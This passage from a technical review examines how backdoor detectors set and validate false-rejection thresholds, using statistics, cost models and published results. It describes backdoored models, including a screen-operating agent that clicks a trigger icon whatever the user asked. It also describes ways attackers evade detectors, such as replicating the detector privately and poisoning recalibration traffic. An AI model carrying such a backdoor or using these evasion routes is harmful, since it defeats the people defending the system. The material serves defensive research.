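A test on a clean model can also include triggered inputs. *Model Pairing Using Embedding Translation for Backdoor Attack Detection* (2024) uses clean validation data to set a threshold for a pair of models, for example at a false-rejection rate of 1%, and then tests the pair on images with triggers. If neither model has a backdoor, the trigger does nothing, so the paper counts every rejection of these images as a false alarm.

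### Why papers choose 0.5%, 1% or 5%

None of these papers bases its preset rate on how much harm a wrong rejection would do. Gao and colleagues say only that a user who is very concerned about security can accept a higher false-rejection rate to reduce the false-acceptance rate. They used a false-rejection rate of 0.5% for many of their tests of attack variants on CIFAR-10, where the entropies of clean and triggered inputs hardly overlapped, so a threshold that rejected few clean inputs still missed almost no triggered ones.

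Their main results use 1%, as do those of TrojDef and RAP. Using the same rate as earlier papers makes detectors easier to compare. Yang and colleagues tested preset rates of 0.5%, 1%, 3% and 5%, citing Gao and colleagues for this choice.

TED and TED-LaST use a false-rejection rate of 5%. *Defending Pre-trained Language Models as Few-shot Learners against Backdoor Attacks* (2023) also aimed for about 5% when it set the threshold for ONION, a defence that removes out-of-place words from a text. *TED-LaST* says that this level "is considered acceptable in practical applications", without giving a reason or naming an application. Whether it is acceptable depends on how many inputs a system handles and what happens to the rejected ones, which a later section discusses.

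Two reasons support a looser threshold in research on path-based detectors. The attacks are harder to separate from clean inputs, so a strict threshold misses more of them. The calibration sets are also small, so a strict threshold depends on very few inputs. With 200 clean inputs, ten lie above a 5% threshold, two above a 1% threshold and only one above a 0.5% threshold.

Some papers use an even higher FRR, such as *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* (2023), which ran STRIP at 15% because this gave a generally good trade-off between detection and false alarms. This setting is generous to STRIP, which the paper compares with its own detector. But a defender could not have chosen 15% for this reason, because measuring the trade-off requires triggered inputs.

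A high preset rate makes more sense when a rejected user can try again, as with a face-recognition login. *NTD* gives formulas for *m* attempts:

FRR after *m* attempts = FRRᵐ,

FAR after *m* attempts = 1 − (1 − FAR)ᵐ.

With an FRR of 5% and a FAR of 1% per attempt, allowing two attempts reduces the FRR to 0.25% and raises the FAR to 1.99%. A defender could therefore preset a high FRR to keep the FAR low, and let legitimate users retry. However, these figures hold only if the attempts are independent. Someone whose picture looks unusual because of poor lighting is likely to be rejected again a few seconds later, so the FRR after two attempts would probably be higher than 0.25%.

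## How far the actual false-rejection rate can stray

A defender who presets a false-rejection rate of 5% will rarely get exactly 5% in use. The threshold depends on which clean inputs happened to be in the calibration set, and later inputs may differ from the calibration inputs. A larger calibration set reduces the sampling error but does not help when the inputs have changed.

### Sampling error

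Suppose the defender holds out *n* clean inputs, scores them, and rejects any later input that scores above the *k*-th largest of these scores. For each held-out input, let *u* be the share of all possible clean inputs that would score higher. If there are no ties, *u* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the score distribution. The input that sets the threshold has the *k*-th smallest *u*, and this *u* is the actual FRR.

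The *n* values of *u* divide the range from 0 to 1 into *n* + 1 gaps with the same average length, so

expected FRR = *k*/(*n* + 1).

The actual FRR varies around this value, following a Beta(*k*, *n* + 1 − *k*) distribution, whose density at a rate *p* is proportional to *p*ᵏ⁻¹(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) derives the same distribution for conformal prediction, a family of methods that use held-out scores to control error rates. The result is called distribution-free because it holds for any detector and any network.

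| Clean inputs *n* | *k* | Expected FRR | Range for 95% of calibration sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 4.8% | 0.1% to 16.8% |
| 50 | 1 | 2.0% | 0.1% to 7.1% |
| 200 | 10 | 5.0% | 2.4% to 8.4% |
| 200 | 2 | 1.0% | 0.1% to 2.8% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 5.0% | 3.7% to 6.4% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.0% | 0.5% to 1.7% |

The usual conformal guarantee covers only the average FRR over possible calibration sets. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) notes that the tail of the Beta distribution gives the probability that a calibration set will produce an FRR above a chosen limit. With 200 inputs and *k* = 10, the realised FRR exceeds 5% for about 45% of calibration sets.

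The plain quantile rule also makes the expected FRR slightly too high. With 200 inputs and a preset FRR of 1%, it uses the 198th score, which is the third largest, so the expected FRR is 3/201, or 1.5%. Using the second largest score corrects this. Ties are possible with TED because its ranks are whole numbers. If the detector accepts inputs that tie with the threshold, ties can only lower the FRR, and the Beta distribution becomes an upper bound.

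### How many clean inputs a low rate needs

With 50 clean inputs, the highest threshold of this kind is the largest score, which gives an expected FRR of 1/51, or about 2%. A defender who wants a lower rate has to collect more clean inputs or, as STRIP does, assume a shape for the tail of the score distribution.

A defender needs more inputs to be confident that the realised FRR is low than to make the expected FRR low. If the threshold is the largest of *n* scores, the realised FRR exceeds 1% only when all *n* scores fall in the lowest 99% of clean scores. The chance of this is 0.99ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at *n* = 299. The expected FRR is then only 0.33%, so the defender gives up some detection for the extra certainty.

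*Conformal Tradeoffs* (Zwart, 2026) describes how to choose *k* from a maximum error rate and an acceptable risk of exceeding it. For 200 clean inputs, a maximum FRR of 5% and a risk of 5%, this gives *k* = 5 and an expected FRR of 2.5%. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) uses the same distribution to find the calibration-set size needed for a chosen confidence.

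A published FRR has a further error because researchers measure it on a finite test set. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) shows that the measured rate follows a Beta-Binomial distribution, which is wider than the Beta distribution alone. With 200 calibration inputs and a preset of 5%, the realised FRR has a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. The standard deviation of the measured FRR is 1.7 points with 1,000 clean test inputs and 3.4 points with 50. TED's measured rates of 4.59% to 5.50% in the SSDT tests are well within the expected range.

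### Fitting and calibrating on the same inputs

The Beta calculation assumes that the detector was fixed before it scored the calibration inputs. If the defender uses the same inputs to fit the detector and to set the threshold, those inputs look more normal than new clean inputs, because the fitted average lies closer to them and the fitted directions of variation match how they happen to vary. The threshold is then too low, and the detector rejects too many new clean inputs.

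The actual false-rejection rate can be more than double the chosen rate. Suppose a detector uses the Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to deviations in directions where clean inputs vary little, and each path has 17 normally distributed coordinates. If the defender fits the distance on 200 clean inputs and sets a threshold that 5% of those same inputs exceed, the detector rejects about 12% of new clean inputs. If the defender uses 1,000 clean inputs instead, it rejects about 6%.

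TED also uses its stored inputs twice, but its measured rates show little sign of harm. Its score depends almost entirely on the distance from the average path, so it has less to overfit. The ranks may also lower the rate. TED ranks each stored input against the others, so that input has one fewer possible neighbour from its own class than a new input does. Its rank therefore tends to be slightly higher.

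LCF, the detector for language models, may be a worse case. Its false-rejection rate was preset to 10% using 200 clean prompts, so the actual rate should be between 6.2% and 14.5% for 95% of calibration sets. The average rates for the four models were all above 12%, and some were above 15%. Fitting and calibrating on the same prompts would make the rate too high, but so would a difference between the calibration and test prompts.

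The simplest remedy is to fit on one part of the clean set and choose the threshold on the rest. According to *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods* (2023), this split gives a guarantee for any algorithm and any data distribution. Methods that reuse their data also need stability, which means roughly that changing one example hardly changes the fitted model.

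Checking the threshold also requires separate data. A threshold set at the tenth largest of 200 calibration scores always rejects nine of those 200 inputs, however good the detector is. Zwart therefore recommends freezing the threshold and measuring the error rate on an independent audit set. If the detector rejects 25 of 500 clean audit inputs, the 95% confidence interval for the FRR is about 3.3% to 7.3%.

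### A guarantee for backdoor detection

Xian, Wang and colleagues, in *A Unified Detection Framework for Inference-Stage Backdoor Defenses*, applied these ideas to incoming inputs. They presented the work at the NeurIPS conference in 2023. They treat detection as a choice between two hypotheses about a quantity *T*(*x*) computed from the input, such as its hidden representation:

- H₀: *T*(*x*) follows the distribution that clean inputs produce.
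- H₁: it does not.

H₁ is stated without reference to a trigger because the defender has no triggered inputs to learn from. For the same reason, the defender cannot guarantee any detection rate without further assumptions. The aim is to maximise the detection rate while keeping the FRR at or below *α*.

To do this, they choose a threshold *λ* such that

share of clean scores at or below *λ* = 1 − *α* + √(ln(2/*δ*)/(2*n*)).

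The actual FRR is then provably at most *α* with probability at least 1 − *δ*. The proof assumes that the clean inputs are independent and come from one distribution, that their scores are also independent and continuous, and that *α* is larger than the square-root term. That term comes from an inequality that limits the gap between the observed and true score distributions at every score at once.

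This makes the guarantee very cautious. With the default of 1,000 clean inputs and *δ* = 5%, the square-root term is 4.3%, so a defender who wants an FRR of at most 5% must set a threshold that only seven of the 1,000 clean scores exceed. The Beta calculation gives the same assurance with 38 scores above the threshold, so the threshold can be much lower and would miss fewer attacks. For an FRR of at most 1%, the theorem requires more than 18,000 clean inputs, compared with 299 for the Beta calculation.

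Xian and colleagues also derive the most powerful rule, the one with the highest detection rate for a given FRR, in a simplified setting. Clean inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and covariance Σ, the classifier is linear with weights *θ*, and the trigger adds a vector *γ* of known length *c*. The attack succeeds most often when *γ* points in the same direction as *θ*, so the best trigger is *γ** = *cθ*/‖*θ*‖. A defender who assumes that the attacker chose this trigger can calculate it from the model. The optimal score is then a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the input *z* is with and without the trigger:

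*s*(*z*) ∝ exp(*z*ᵀΣ⁻¹*z* − (*z* − *γ**)ᵀΣ⁻¹(*z* − *γ**)).

For a real network, the defender knows neither distribution, so they use the Mahalanobis distance between the input's representation at one late layer and the average representation of clean inputs. This keeps only the part of the formula that measures distance from clean inputs. The optimality proof does not apply to it, because it measures departures in every direction, whereas the optimal rule measures them along the trigger's direction.

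They also shrink the covariance matrix towards one with equal variance in every direction. In one network the layer had 4,096 activations but the defender had only 1,000 clean inputs, so the ordinary covariance matrix could not be inverted. The algorithm fits the distance and sets the threshold on the same clean set, which can break the proof's requirement. To limit this problem, they split the clean set in two, fit on the larger part, and choose an amount of shrinkage for which a statistical test finds no difference between the two parts' scores. Such a test can miss a small difference, so setting the threshold on the smaller part would be safer.

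In the experiments, the false-rejection rate, averaged over ten runs, stayed close to the preset limit. But the plots cover limits from 0% to 100%, so they show little about accuracy near 1%, and the averages do not show how often a single run exceeded its limit. The table gives the AUROC for some of the attacks.

| Attack | STRIP, CIFAR-10 | Xian and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | STRIP, GTSRB | Xian and colleagues, GTSRB |
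|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch (BadNets) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Warping (WaNet) | 0.39 | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.99 |
| Adap-Blend | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.99 |
| Adap-Patch | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.87 |
| Source-specific (TaCT) | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.71 |

The detector did much better than STRIP on most of these attacks but still had difficulty with TaCT on GTSRB. An adaptive attack that reduced the Mahalanobis distance during training lowered its AUROC on GTSRB to 0.82. The guarantee on false rejections holds regardless of how many backdoored inputs the detector catches.

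### When new inputs differ from the calibration set

All these guarantees assume exchangeability, which means shuffling the calibration inputs and future clean inputs would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one fixed source are exchangeable. A new camera can break the assumption by adding blur or changing the colours, which may alter hidden representations even when the network still classifies the pictures correctly.

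A small shift in clean scores can raise the FRR substantially. Suppose clean scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and a new camera raises them all by 0.5. A threshold set for an FRR of 5% then rejects 12.6% of clean inputs, and one set for 1% rejects 3.4%, a larger relative increase. Collecting more pictures from the old camera would only give a more precise estimate of the outdated threshold.

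New users can have the same effect if their faces, accents or writing differ from those in the calibration set. Repeated inputs from a few people are also a problem, because 200 photographs of ten people contain less information about the next user than one photograph each of 200 people. For the ten people, the Beta calculation with *n* = 200 would give too narrow a range.

A mismatch can also lower the false-positive rate. *CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) judges whole models by comparing each one with clean models of the same architecture, which the defender trains. The defender's models are trained on less data than the models under inspection and tend to have higher anomaly scores. A threshold based on their scores is therefore too high, which reduces false positives but can also cause the defender to miss backdoored models.

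To make the detector flag more models, a defender can discard the highest calibration scores as outliers. For 100 calibration models and a preset rate of 5%, the average of the Beta bound is 5.9% with no scores discarded, 14.9% with ten discarded and 24.8% with 20 discarded. The corresponding measured false-positive rates on CIFAR-10 were 0%, 20% and 25%, while those on GTSRB and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, stayed at 0%. By the same arithmetic, a defender who discards the ten highest of 200 clean input scores and then presets 5% on the rest should expect an FRR of about 9.5%.

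### A high rate in one class

If a detector uses one threshold for ten equally common classes, and rejects 2% of clean inputs from nine of them and 32% from the tenth, its overall FRR is 5%. If the tenth class grows from 10% to 40% of the traffic, the overall FRR rises to 14%, even though the rate within each class has not changed.

When the defender knows the new proportions, weighting the calibration scores can correct the average false-rejection rate. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) studies the realised error rates of these weighted thresholds. In the example, each score from the tenth class would get a weight of 4 and each of the others a weight of 0.67. By a common rule of thumb, 200 weighted scores then set the threshold about as precisely as 100 unweighted ones. Weighting cannot correct for a class or camera missing from the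 calibration set, and it leaves the rates of the individual classes unequal.

Setting a separate threshold for each class directly addresses unequal FRRs across classes, but it requires enough clean inputs in every class. With 20 clean inputs per class and the highest score as the threshold, each class has an expected FRR of 4.8%, but the chance that at least one of ten classes exceeds 10% is 73%. With 200 per class and *k* = 10, that chance is about 3.5%.

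Lin and colleagues found large errors in the false-rejection rate when they cleaned training sets with unequal classes. Their detector, RPP, measures how much random noise changes a model's output probabilities and treats unusually small changes as suspicious. They state that, with 100 calibration images and a preset rate of 5%, the actual rate for a given calibration set is at most about 6%. But their own proof gives a Beta distribution under which about 44% of calibration sets would exceed that limit, and 95% should give rates between 2.2% and 11.3%. The measured rates for a fixed-patch attack reached 31.2%, far more than sampling error can explain.

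Drawing the calibration images in the same class proportions as the training set lowered the rates for this attack to between 0.5% and 13.7%, but the rate still reached 23.0% for other attacks on CIFAR-10. A remaining difference may be that the model had trained on the inspected images but not on the calibration images. Noise probably changes the model's answers less on images it has learned, which would make clean training images look suspicious.

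TED's false-positive rate also rose as class sizes became more unequal. The table shows its results on CIFAR-10 training sets with warped images. The imbalance ratio is the size of the largest class divided by the size of the smallest.

| Imbalance ratio | 1 | 2 | 10 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TED, detection rate | 92.6% | 88.4% | 76.5% | 54.3% | 29.7% |
| TED, false-positive rate | 8.8% | 11.9% | 16.4% | 17.7% | 22.7% |

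Lin and colleagues attribute this to distorted activations, which make clean images from small classes resemble poisoned ones. They do not report the rates for each class, so the table doesn't show whether the small classes had most of the false positives. They warn that unrepresentative calibration data can produce uneven rates, especially for underrepresented groups.

### Clean models with a different learning rate

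A harmless difference in training can shift the false-rejection rate, as a new camera can. The detector in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* judges whole language models rather than individual inputs, by comparing a model's weight changes with those of clean models.

All the clean models used for calibration were trained with the same learning rate. The detector wrongly flagged two of six other clean models. Those two were trained at a quarter of that rate and scored 1.05 and 1.06 times the threshold. Their weights had changed less than usual, which raised their scores. Rescaling every model's weight changes to a size typical of clean models removed both false positives, and the detector still flagged every backdoored model in the test. With only six clean models, however, zero false positives is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to 39%.

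Normalising can also remove the signal. The same study divided the score at each location in the network by the highest score that a clean model produced there. Its method could then identify part of the trigger for only three of eight ordinary backdoors, down from all eight. The locations where clean models varied most were also those where the trigger's signal was strongest.

### Recalibrating on live traffic

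When inputs change, a defender can set a new threshold from recent traffic. This brings the calibration set closer to current inputs, but the new set is not known to be clean, because an attacker who can submit inputs can add triggered ones to it.

Suppose a share *π* of the recent inputs carries a trigger, all of these score higher than the clean ones, and the new threshold rejects the top share *α*. If *π* is smaller than *α*, the detector still catches every attack, and the realised FRR falls to

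(*α* − *π*)/(1 − *π*).

With *α* at 5% and *π* at 3%, the actual false-rejection rate is about 2.1%. If *π* is larger than *α*, the threshold lies among the triggered scores, and the detection rate falls to *α*/*π*. A low preset *α* is therefore easier to corrupt. With *α* at 1% and *π* at 3%, the detector catches only a third of the attacks.

Using TED carries another risk if the defender also replaces its stored inputs with live ones. Live inputs have no labels, so the defender might use the model's answers as labels. A triggered cat would then be stored as a "dog". It could be the nearest "dog" to the next triggered cat at every layer, which would give that cat a rank of 1 throughout, the most normal path possible.

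Recalibrating only on accepted inputs excludes the attacks that the detector already catches, but it also excludes the most unusual clean inputs. If the defender repeats this with a preset false-rejection rate of 5%, the threshold falls each time. After ten rounds on otherwise unchanged traffic, the detector would reject about 40% of clean inputs.

A safer approach is to draw a random sample from all traffic, including rejected inputs, and have people check it before use. They could remove pictures with a visible patch but might miss slight warping. Lin and colleagues leave poisoned calibration data outside their threat model, so their guarantee does not cover it. The defender should also keep the original trusted set and compare the old and new thresholds, but cannot tell from the scores alone whether a large rise in the threshold comes from a new camera or an attacker.

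## What a detection figure means for a system in use

A detector that does well in published tests can still be unusable in a real system, even if it keeps to its preset false-rejection rate, because the harm from false rejections depends on how many clean inputs arrive for each triggered one. Published tests often contain about as many triggered inputs as clean ones, while a real system may receive thousands of clean inputs for every attack.

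### Rebuilding a published result

In the main CIFAR-10 test of Mo and colleagues, TED rejected all 2,000 pictures with a working trigger. It also rejected 55 of the 1,000 pictures without a trigger and 40 of the 1,000 with an inert one, or 4.75% of the harmless pictures. These counts reproduce two summary figures in the paper:

accuracy = (2,000 + 1,905)/4,000 = 97.63%,

precision = 2,000/(2,000 + 95) = 95.47%.

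The same calculation can reveal reporting errors. For GTSRB, it gives TED a precision of 97.3%, but the paper reports 98.63%. That is also TED's accuracy on GTSRB, so someone probably copied the wrong number. The error is too small to change the ranking of the detectors.

Both figures depend on the share of test inputs that carry a working trigger. In use, this share, called the prevalence, is usually much lower than one half. The table keeps TED's error rates fixed and changes only the prevalence.

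| Prevalence | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95.5% | 97.6% |
| 10% | 70.1% | 95.7% |
| 1% | 17.5% | 95.3% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 95.3% |

As triggered inputs become rarer, precision falls sharply but accuracy hardly changes, so accuracy is the more misleading figure. On a balanced test, accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of harmless inputs that the detector accepts. When triggered inputs are rare, accuracy depends almost entirely on the second. In the same test, TED caught every attack, while STRIP caught none and rejected 6% of ordinary pictures. If 1 in 10,000 inputs were triggered, STRIP's accuracy would still be 94.0%, compared with 94.5% for TED.

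A detector that accepted everything would be more accurate than both, at 99.99%. Provost and Fawcett make the same point in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* with a class ratio of 999 to 1, where always choosing the more common class is right 99.9% of the time.

### A million inputs a day

Suppose a system receives a million inputs a day and 1 in 10,000 carries a trigger. Nobody knows how common backdoor triggers are in real traffic, but *Machine Learning in Cyber-Security* (2018) describes imbalances of 1 to 10,000 as common in security data. Almost all the harmless inputs would be ordinary, so the relevant false-rejection rate for TED is 5.5%, not the 4.75% that includes inputs with inert triggers. The middle column shows the results if a stricter threshold missed no triggered inputs. The last column uses a detection rate of 92.5%, which TED exceeded on all three datasets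 when Mo and colleagues preset a false-rejection rate of 1%.

| | FRR 5.5%, detection 100% | FRR 1%, detection 100% | FRR 1%, detection 92.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered inputs caught | 100 | 100 | 92 or 93 |
| Clean inputs rejected | about 55,000 | about 10,000 | about 10,000 |
| Precision | 0.18% | 0.99% | 0.92% |

With *p* for the prevalence, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the FRR,

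precision = *pd*/(*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

For half of all rejections to be correct, *f* must be about *p* times *d*, which here is one clean input in 10,000. Setting a threshold with that expected FRR directly from clean scores requires 9,999 calibration inputs, about fifty times as many as TED used on CIFAR-10.

Even at a precision of 0.18%, a rejected input is 18 times as likely to carry a trigger as a random one, so rejection is a reasonable way to decide what to examine next. But if a person needs ten seconds per picture, examining the 55,000 rejected pictures takes 153 hours, a full day's work for 19 people. At an FRR of 1%, it takes 28 hours.

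*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends that papers discuss false positives in relation to the number of harmless inputs, so that readers can estimate this workload. It also warns that precision misleads when a test contains too many attacks, and suggests using the Matthews correlation coefficient instead. This coefficient combines all four counts of right and wrong decisions into one number, which is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for guessing. For TED, however, it is 0.95 on the balanced test and 0.04 in the million-input example, so it also has to be calculated at a realistic prevalence.

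Defenders' own experience can also mislead them, because they hear complaints from wrongly rejected users but may not notice successful attacks. *Machine Learning in Cyber-Security* warns that customers and vendors who cannot measure missed attacks tend to compete on reducing false alarms, which may put the systems they protect at greater risk.

### Equal AUROC, unequal detection

Two detectors can have the same AUROC and behave very differently at the threshold a defender would choose. Here is an invented pair:

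- Detector A gives 90% of triggered inputs a higher score than any clean input. It scores the remaining 10% as if they were clean.
- Detector B gives every triggered input a higher score than 95% of clean inputs but a lower one than the top 5%.

For A, the AUROC is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. For B it is also 0.95, because a triggered input scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one 95% of the time.

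| FRR | Detection rate of A | Detection rate of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90.1% | 0% |
| 4% | 90.4% | 0% |
| 6% | 90.6% | 100% |

Kou and colleagues found a similar gap in practice. In one of their attacks on a model that operates a device from screenshots, the trigger is a small icon at a random place on the screen, and the model clicks it whatever the user asked for. A detector that measured how far the model's last hidden state lay from those of clean steps had an AUROC of 0.989, and their own detector, IDEA, had an AUROC of 0.991. At a target FRR of 1%, the distance detector caught 53.2% of the attacks and IDEA caught 96.2%. At 0.5%, they caught 27.6% and 70.2%.

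Ranking detectors by AUROC can put them in the wrong order for use at a low false-rejection rate. A third detector in the same test had an AUROC of only 0.947 but caught 73.9% of the attacks at a 1% false-rejection rate, about 20 percentage points more than the distance measure.

Researchers have met the same difficulty in membership inference, the task of guessing whether an example was in a model's training data. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) criticizes balanced accuracy for treating both kinds of error alike, and recommends reporting the detection rate at a low false-positive rate. *ImpMIA* (2025) describes two methods that both have an AUROC of about 0.81, though one fails at low false-positive rates. *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (2026) measures detection at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, but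 also says balanced accuracy is still useful when both errors do about equal harm.

### What a perfect score can establish

TED missed none of 2,000 triggered pictures, but its true miss rate may not be zero. If the miss rate were *m*, the chance of no misses in 2,000 independent tests would be (1 − *m*)²⁰⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when *m* is 0.15%, so the result rules out only higher rates with 95% confidence. When there are no misses, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests. At a miss rate of 0.15%, a system receiving 100 triggered inputs a day would let about one through each week.

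The paper's detection rates suggest that some of the tests were smaller than described. The rates for the four rival detectors are all multiples of 0.25%, which is the step size for 400 triggered pictures. With 2,000 pictures, the steps would be 0.05%. If TED was also tested on only 400, its perfect score is compatible with a miss rate of up to 0.75%.

The size of the test limits claims about clean inputs in the same way. A detector that rejects none of 1,000 clean pictures could still have an FRR of 0.3%, or 3,000 wrong rejections a day in the example. To show that the FRR is below 0.01%, researchers need about 30,000 clean inputs with no rejections.

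These limits also apply only to the attack and the network in the test. Retraining the same digit network with different settings gave STRIP miss rates from 0.1% to 20%. Testing more pictures on one network would not have revealed that spread, so a defender would learn more from testing ten networks with 200 triggered pictures each than from testing one network with 2,000.

### Choosing a threshold from the costs

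A defender who can put a cost on each kind of error can choose the threshold that makes the expected total smallest. Let *R* be the cost of a false rejection and *M* the cost of a miss. The expected cost per input is

*p*(1 − *d*)*M* + (1 − *p*)*fR*.

Lowering the threshold a little raises the detection rate by Δ*d* and the FRR by Δ*f*. The change saves *pM*Δ*d* in missed attacks and adds (1 − *p*)*R*Δ*f* in false rejections. It pays until the two are equal, which happens where

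Δ*d*/Δ*f* = (1 − *p*)*R*/(*pM*).

The left side is the slope of the curve that plots detection against FRR. This curve is usually steep at strict thresholds and flatter at loose ones, so a large value on the right means the threshold should be strict. Provost and Fawcett give an example with five harmless cases for every harmful one. If both errors are equally bad, the slope is 5. If a miss is 25 times as bad as a false alarm, the slope is 1/5.

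Two invented systems show how far apart the answers can be. Each handles a million inputs, 100 of them triggered.

- A company's door locks recognise faces. A false rejection costs $2 of an employee's time, and an intruder costs $20,000. The slope is 0.9999 × 2/(0.0001 × 20,000), or about 1.
- An app sorts photographs into albums. A false rejection leaves a photograph unsorted, which costs the user 5 cents of effort, and a miss puts it in the wrong album, which costs 50 cents. The slope is 0.9999 × 0.05/(0.0001 × 0.5), or about 1,000.

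Suppose clean and triggered scores follow the two bell curves used earlier, centred at 0 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 1. The slope at a threshold *t* is the height of the triggered curve divided by the height of the clean curve, or e^(3*t* − 4.5). The best threshold is then 1.50 for the locks and 3.80 for the photo sorter.

| Threshold | FRR | Attacks missed, of 100 | Cost, door locks | Cost, photo sorter |
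|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 0% | 100 | $2,000,000 | $50 |
| 1.50 | 6.7% | 7 | $267,000 | $3,343 |
| 1.64 | 5% | 9 | $275,000 | $2,504 |
| 2.33 | 1% | 25 | $521,000 | $512 |
| 3.80 | 0.007% | 79 | $1,578,000 | $43 |

The common preset of a 5% false-rejection rate is nearly ideal for the locks. For the photo sorter, that setting costs fifty times as much as having no detector. Even the best threshold saves only $7 per million photographs, which might not cover the electricity needed to run the detector.

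Defenders can't use the rule in full, because they don't know the detection curve for an attack they have never seen. They can still use it to set an upper limit on the FRR. A detector pays for itself only if *d*/*f* is larger than the slope on the right of the formula, and *d* cannot exceed 1, so the FRR must stay below 1 divided by that slope. For the photo sorter this limit is 0.1%, so any detector with an FRR of 1% would lose money, however many attacks it caught. For the locks the limit is 100%, so it doesn't restrict the choice of FRR.

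The choice between detectors also depends on costs. Detector B would be better for the locks. At a threshold that rejects 5% of clean inputs, it would catch every attack and cost $100,000, while detector A at its strictest would miss ten intruders and cost $200,000. The photo sorter should use A, which would cost $5 compared with $2,500 for B. The better choice changes at a slope of 2, which is the slope of the straight line between those two operating points.

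Provost and Fawcett point out that costs and proportions are seldom known exactly and often change, and they recommend keeping every detector that could be best under some conditions. With backdoors, the estimated prevalence can change suddenly. Before any attack, the estimate has to include the chance that the model has no backdoor, but confirming one triggered input removes that doubt. If the photo sorter's operator then raised the estimate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the best threshold would drop from 3.80 to 2.26 and the FRR would rise to 1.2%. Replacing the model would be better, but it may take time.

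### When the attacker can try again

A detection rate describes one attempt, and an attacker at a door may need only one success. With TED's four-sigma threshold, which caught 92.4% of triggered pictures, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts passes is

1 − 0.924¹⁰ = 55%.

Raising the detection rate to 99% reduces this to 10%. Locking the door after three rejections, with the rate still at 92.4%, reduces it to 21%.

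Real attempts are rarely independent. TED gives the same picture the same score every time, so submitting one picture ten times is no better than submitting it once. In the extreme case, 7.6% of attackers would pass on every attempt and the rest on none, so trying again would not raise an attacker's chance of passing above 7.6%.

Dependence can also help the attacker. Someone who finds one picture that passes can reuse it successfully until the defender changes the model or the detector. The attacker who planted the backdoor usually has a copy of the model. With a similar set of clean pictures, this attacker could build an approximate copy of the detector, try thousands of triggered pictures in private and submit only the one that the copy rates as most normal. The published detection rate would then be a poor guide to whether that picture is caught, because it is an average over pictures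 that were not selected to evade the detector.

False rejections of clean inputs also accumulate over repeated checks. IDEA checks every step that a device-operating model takes, and it wrongly flagged 0.6% to 0.8% of clean steps. If errors at different steps were independent, a rate of 0.7% per step would interrupt 13% of harmless 20-step tasks, and the per-task rate is what a user notices.

### Blocking, and which misses matter

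The simplest response to a rejection is to refuse the input. *BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how this affects a system's usefulness. Its detector protects vision encoders, networks that turn a picture into a vector for other models to use. The detector masks more and more of the picture and records the encoder's output at each step. If the picture contains a trigger, the output stays nearly constant until the masking disables the trigger, and then changes sharply. The detector groups the outputs by distance and rejects the picture if they form more than one cluster.

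In a test on traffic signs, 5% of the pictures carried a trigger from Drupe, an attack designed to make the encoder's outputs similar for triggered and clean pictures.

| | Rejected | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures | 2,138 | 9,860 | 11,998 |
| Triggered pictures | 523 | 109 | 632 |

The detector catches 82.8% of backdoored inputs, and its precision, the share of flagged inputs that are backdoored, is 19.7%. The false-rejection rate calculated from the counts is 17.8%, although the paper's main results list 19.18% for the same attack. If 1 in 10,000 inputs were backdoored, precision would fall below 0.05%.

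Huang and colleagues report that blocking rejected pictures lowers accuracy on clean pictures from 74.99% to 55.95%, if every rejected clean picture counts as an error. Their counts and accuracies imply a smaller fall, to about 64%, which is still a loss of 11 percentage points. The system had correctly classified 73.98% of the clean pictures it rejected, compared with 78.03% of those it let through, so most false rejections discarded a correct answer.

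The miss rate overstates the harm from missed attacks, because the backdoor often failed on them. It worked on only 48.98% of the triggered pictures that the detector missed, compared with 89.51% of those it caught. The 48.98% equals 48 out of 98, so the calculation probably left out 11 of the missed pictures, perhaps because they already belonged to the target class. The 48 successful attacks are 7.6% of all the triggered pictures, less than half the miss rate of 17.2%.

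This result makes sense for a detector that looks for the trigger's effect, since a trigger with no effect leaves little to find. But it comes from one test of one attack, and an attacker who can choose among pictures will look for ones that get past the detector and still activate the backdoor. The result also shows why researchers need to state which triggered inputs they count. Kou and colleagues count only the steps on which the model obeyed the trigger, 908 of 1,000 for the icon attack. Counting all 1,000 could have lowered their detection rate without making the system less safe.

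### Review and second tests

A second test can reduce the number of inputs that a person has to review, although some unusual clean inputs will fail both tests.

IDEA first runs a quick test that measures how far the hidden state is from clean ones. About 5% of clean steps and 98% to 100% of triggered steps exceed its loose threshold. On those steps, IDEA runs a slower test that changes the user's instruction, blurs parts of the screen, and measures how much each change moves the hidden state. On a clean step, changing the instruction should move the hidden state a lot, and blurring an unrelated part of the screen should not.

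The second test flagged about one in seven of the clean steps that reached it, which explains the overall rate of 0.6% to 0.8%. Removing the first stage reduced detection of the icon attack from 96.2% to 88.1%, because the threshold then had to allow for every clean step.

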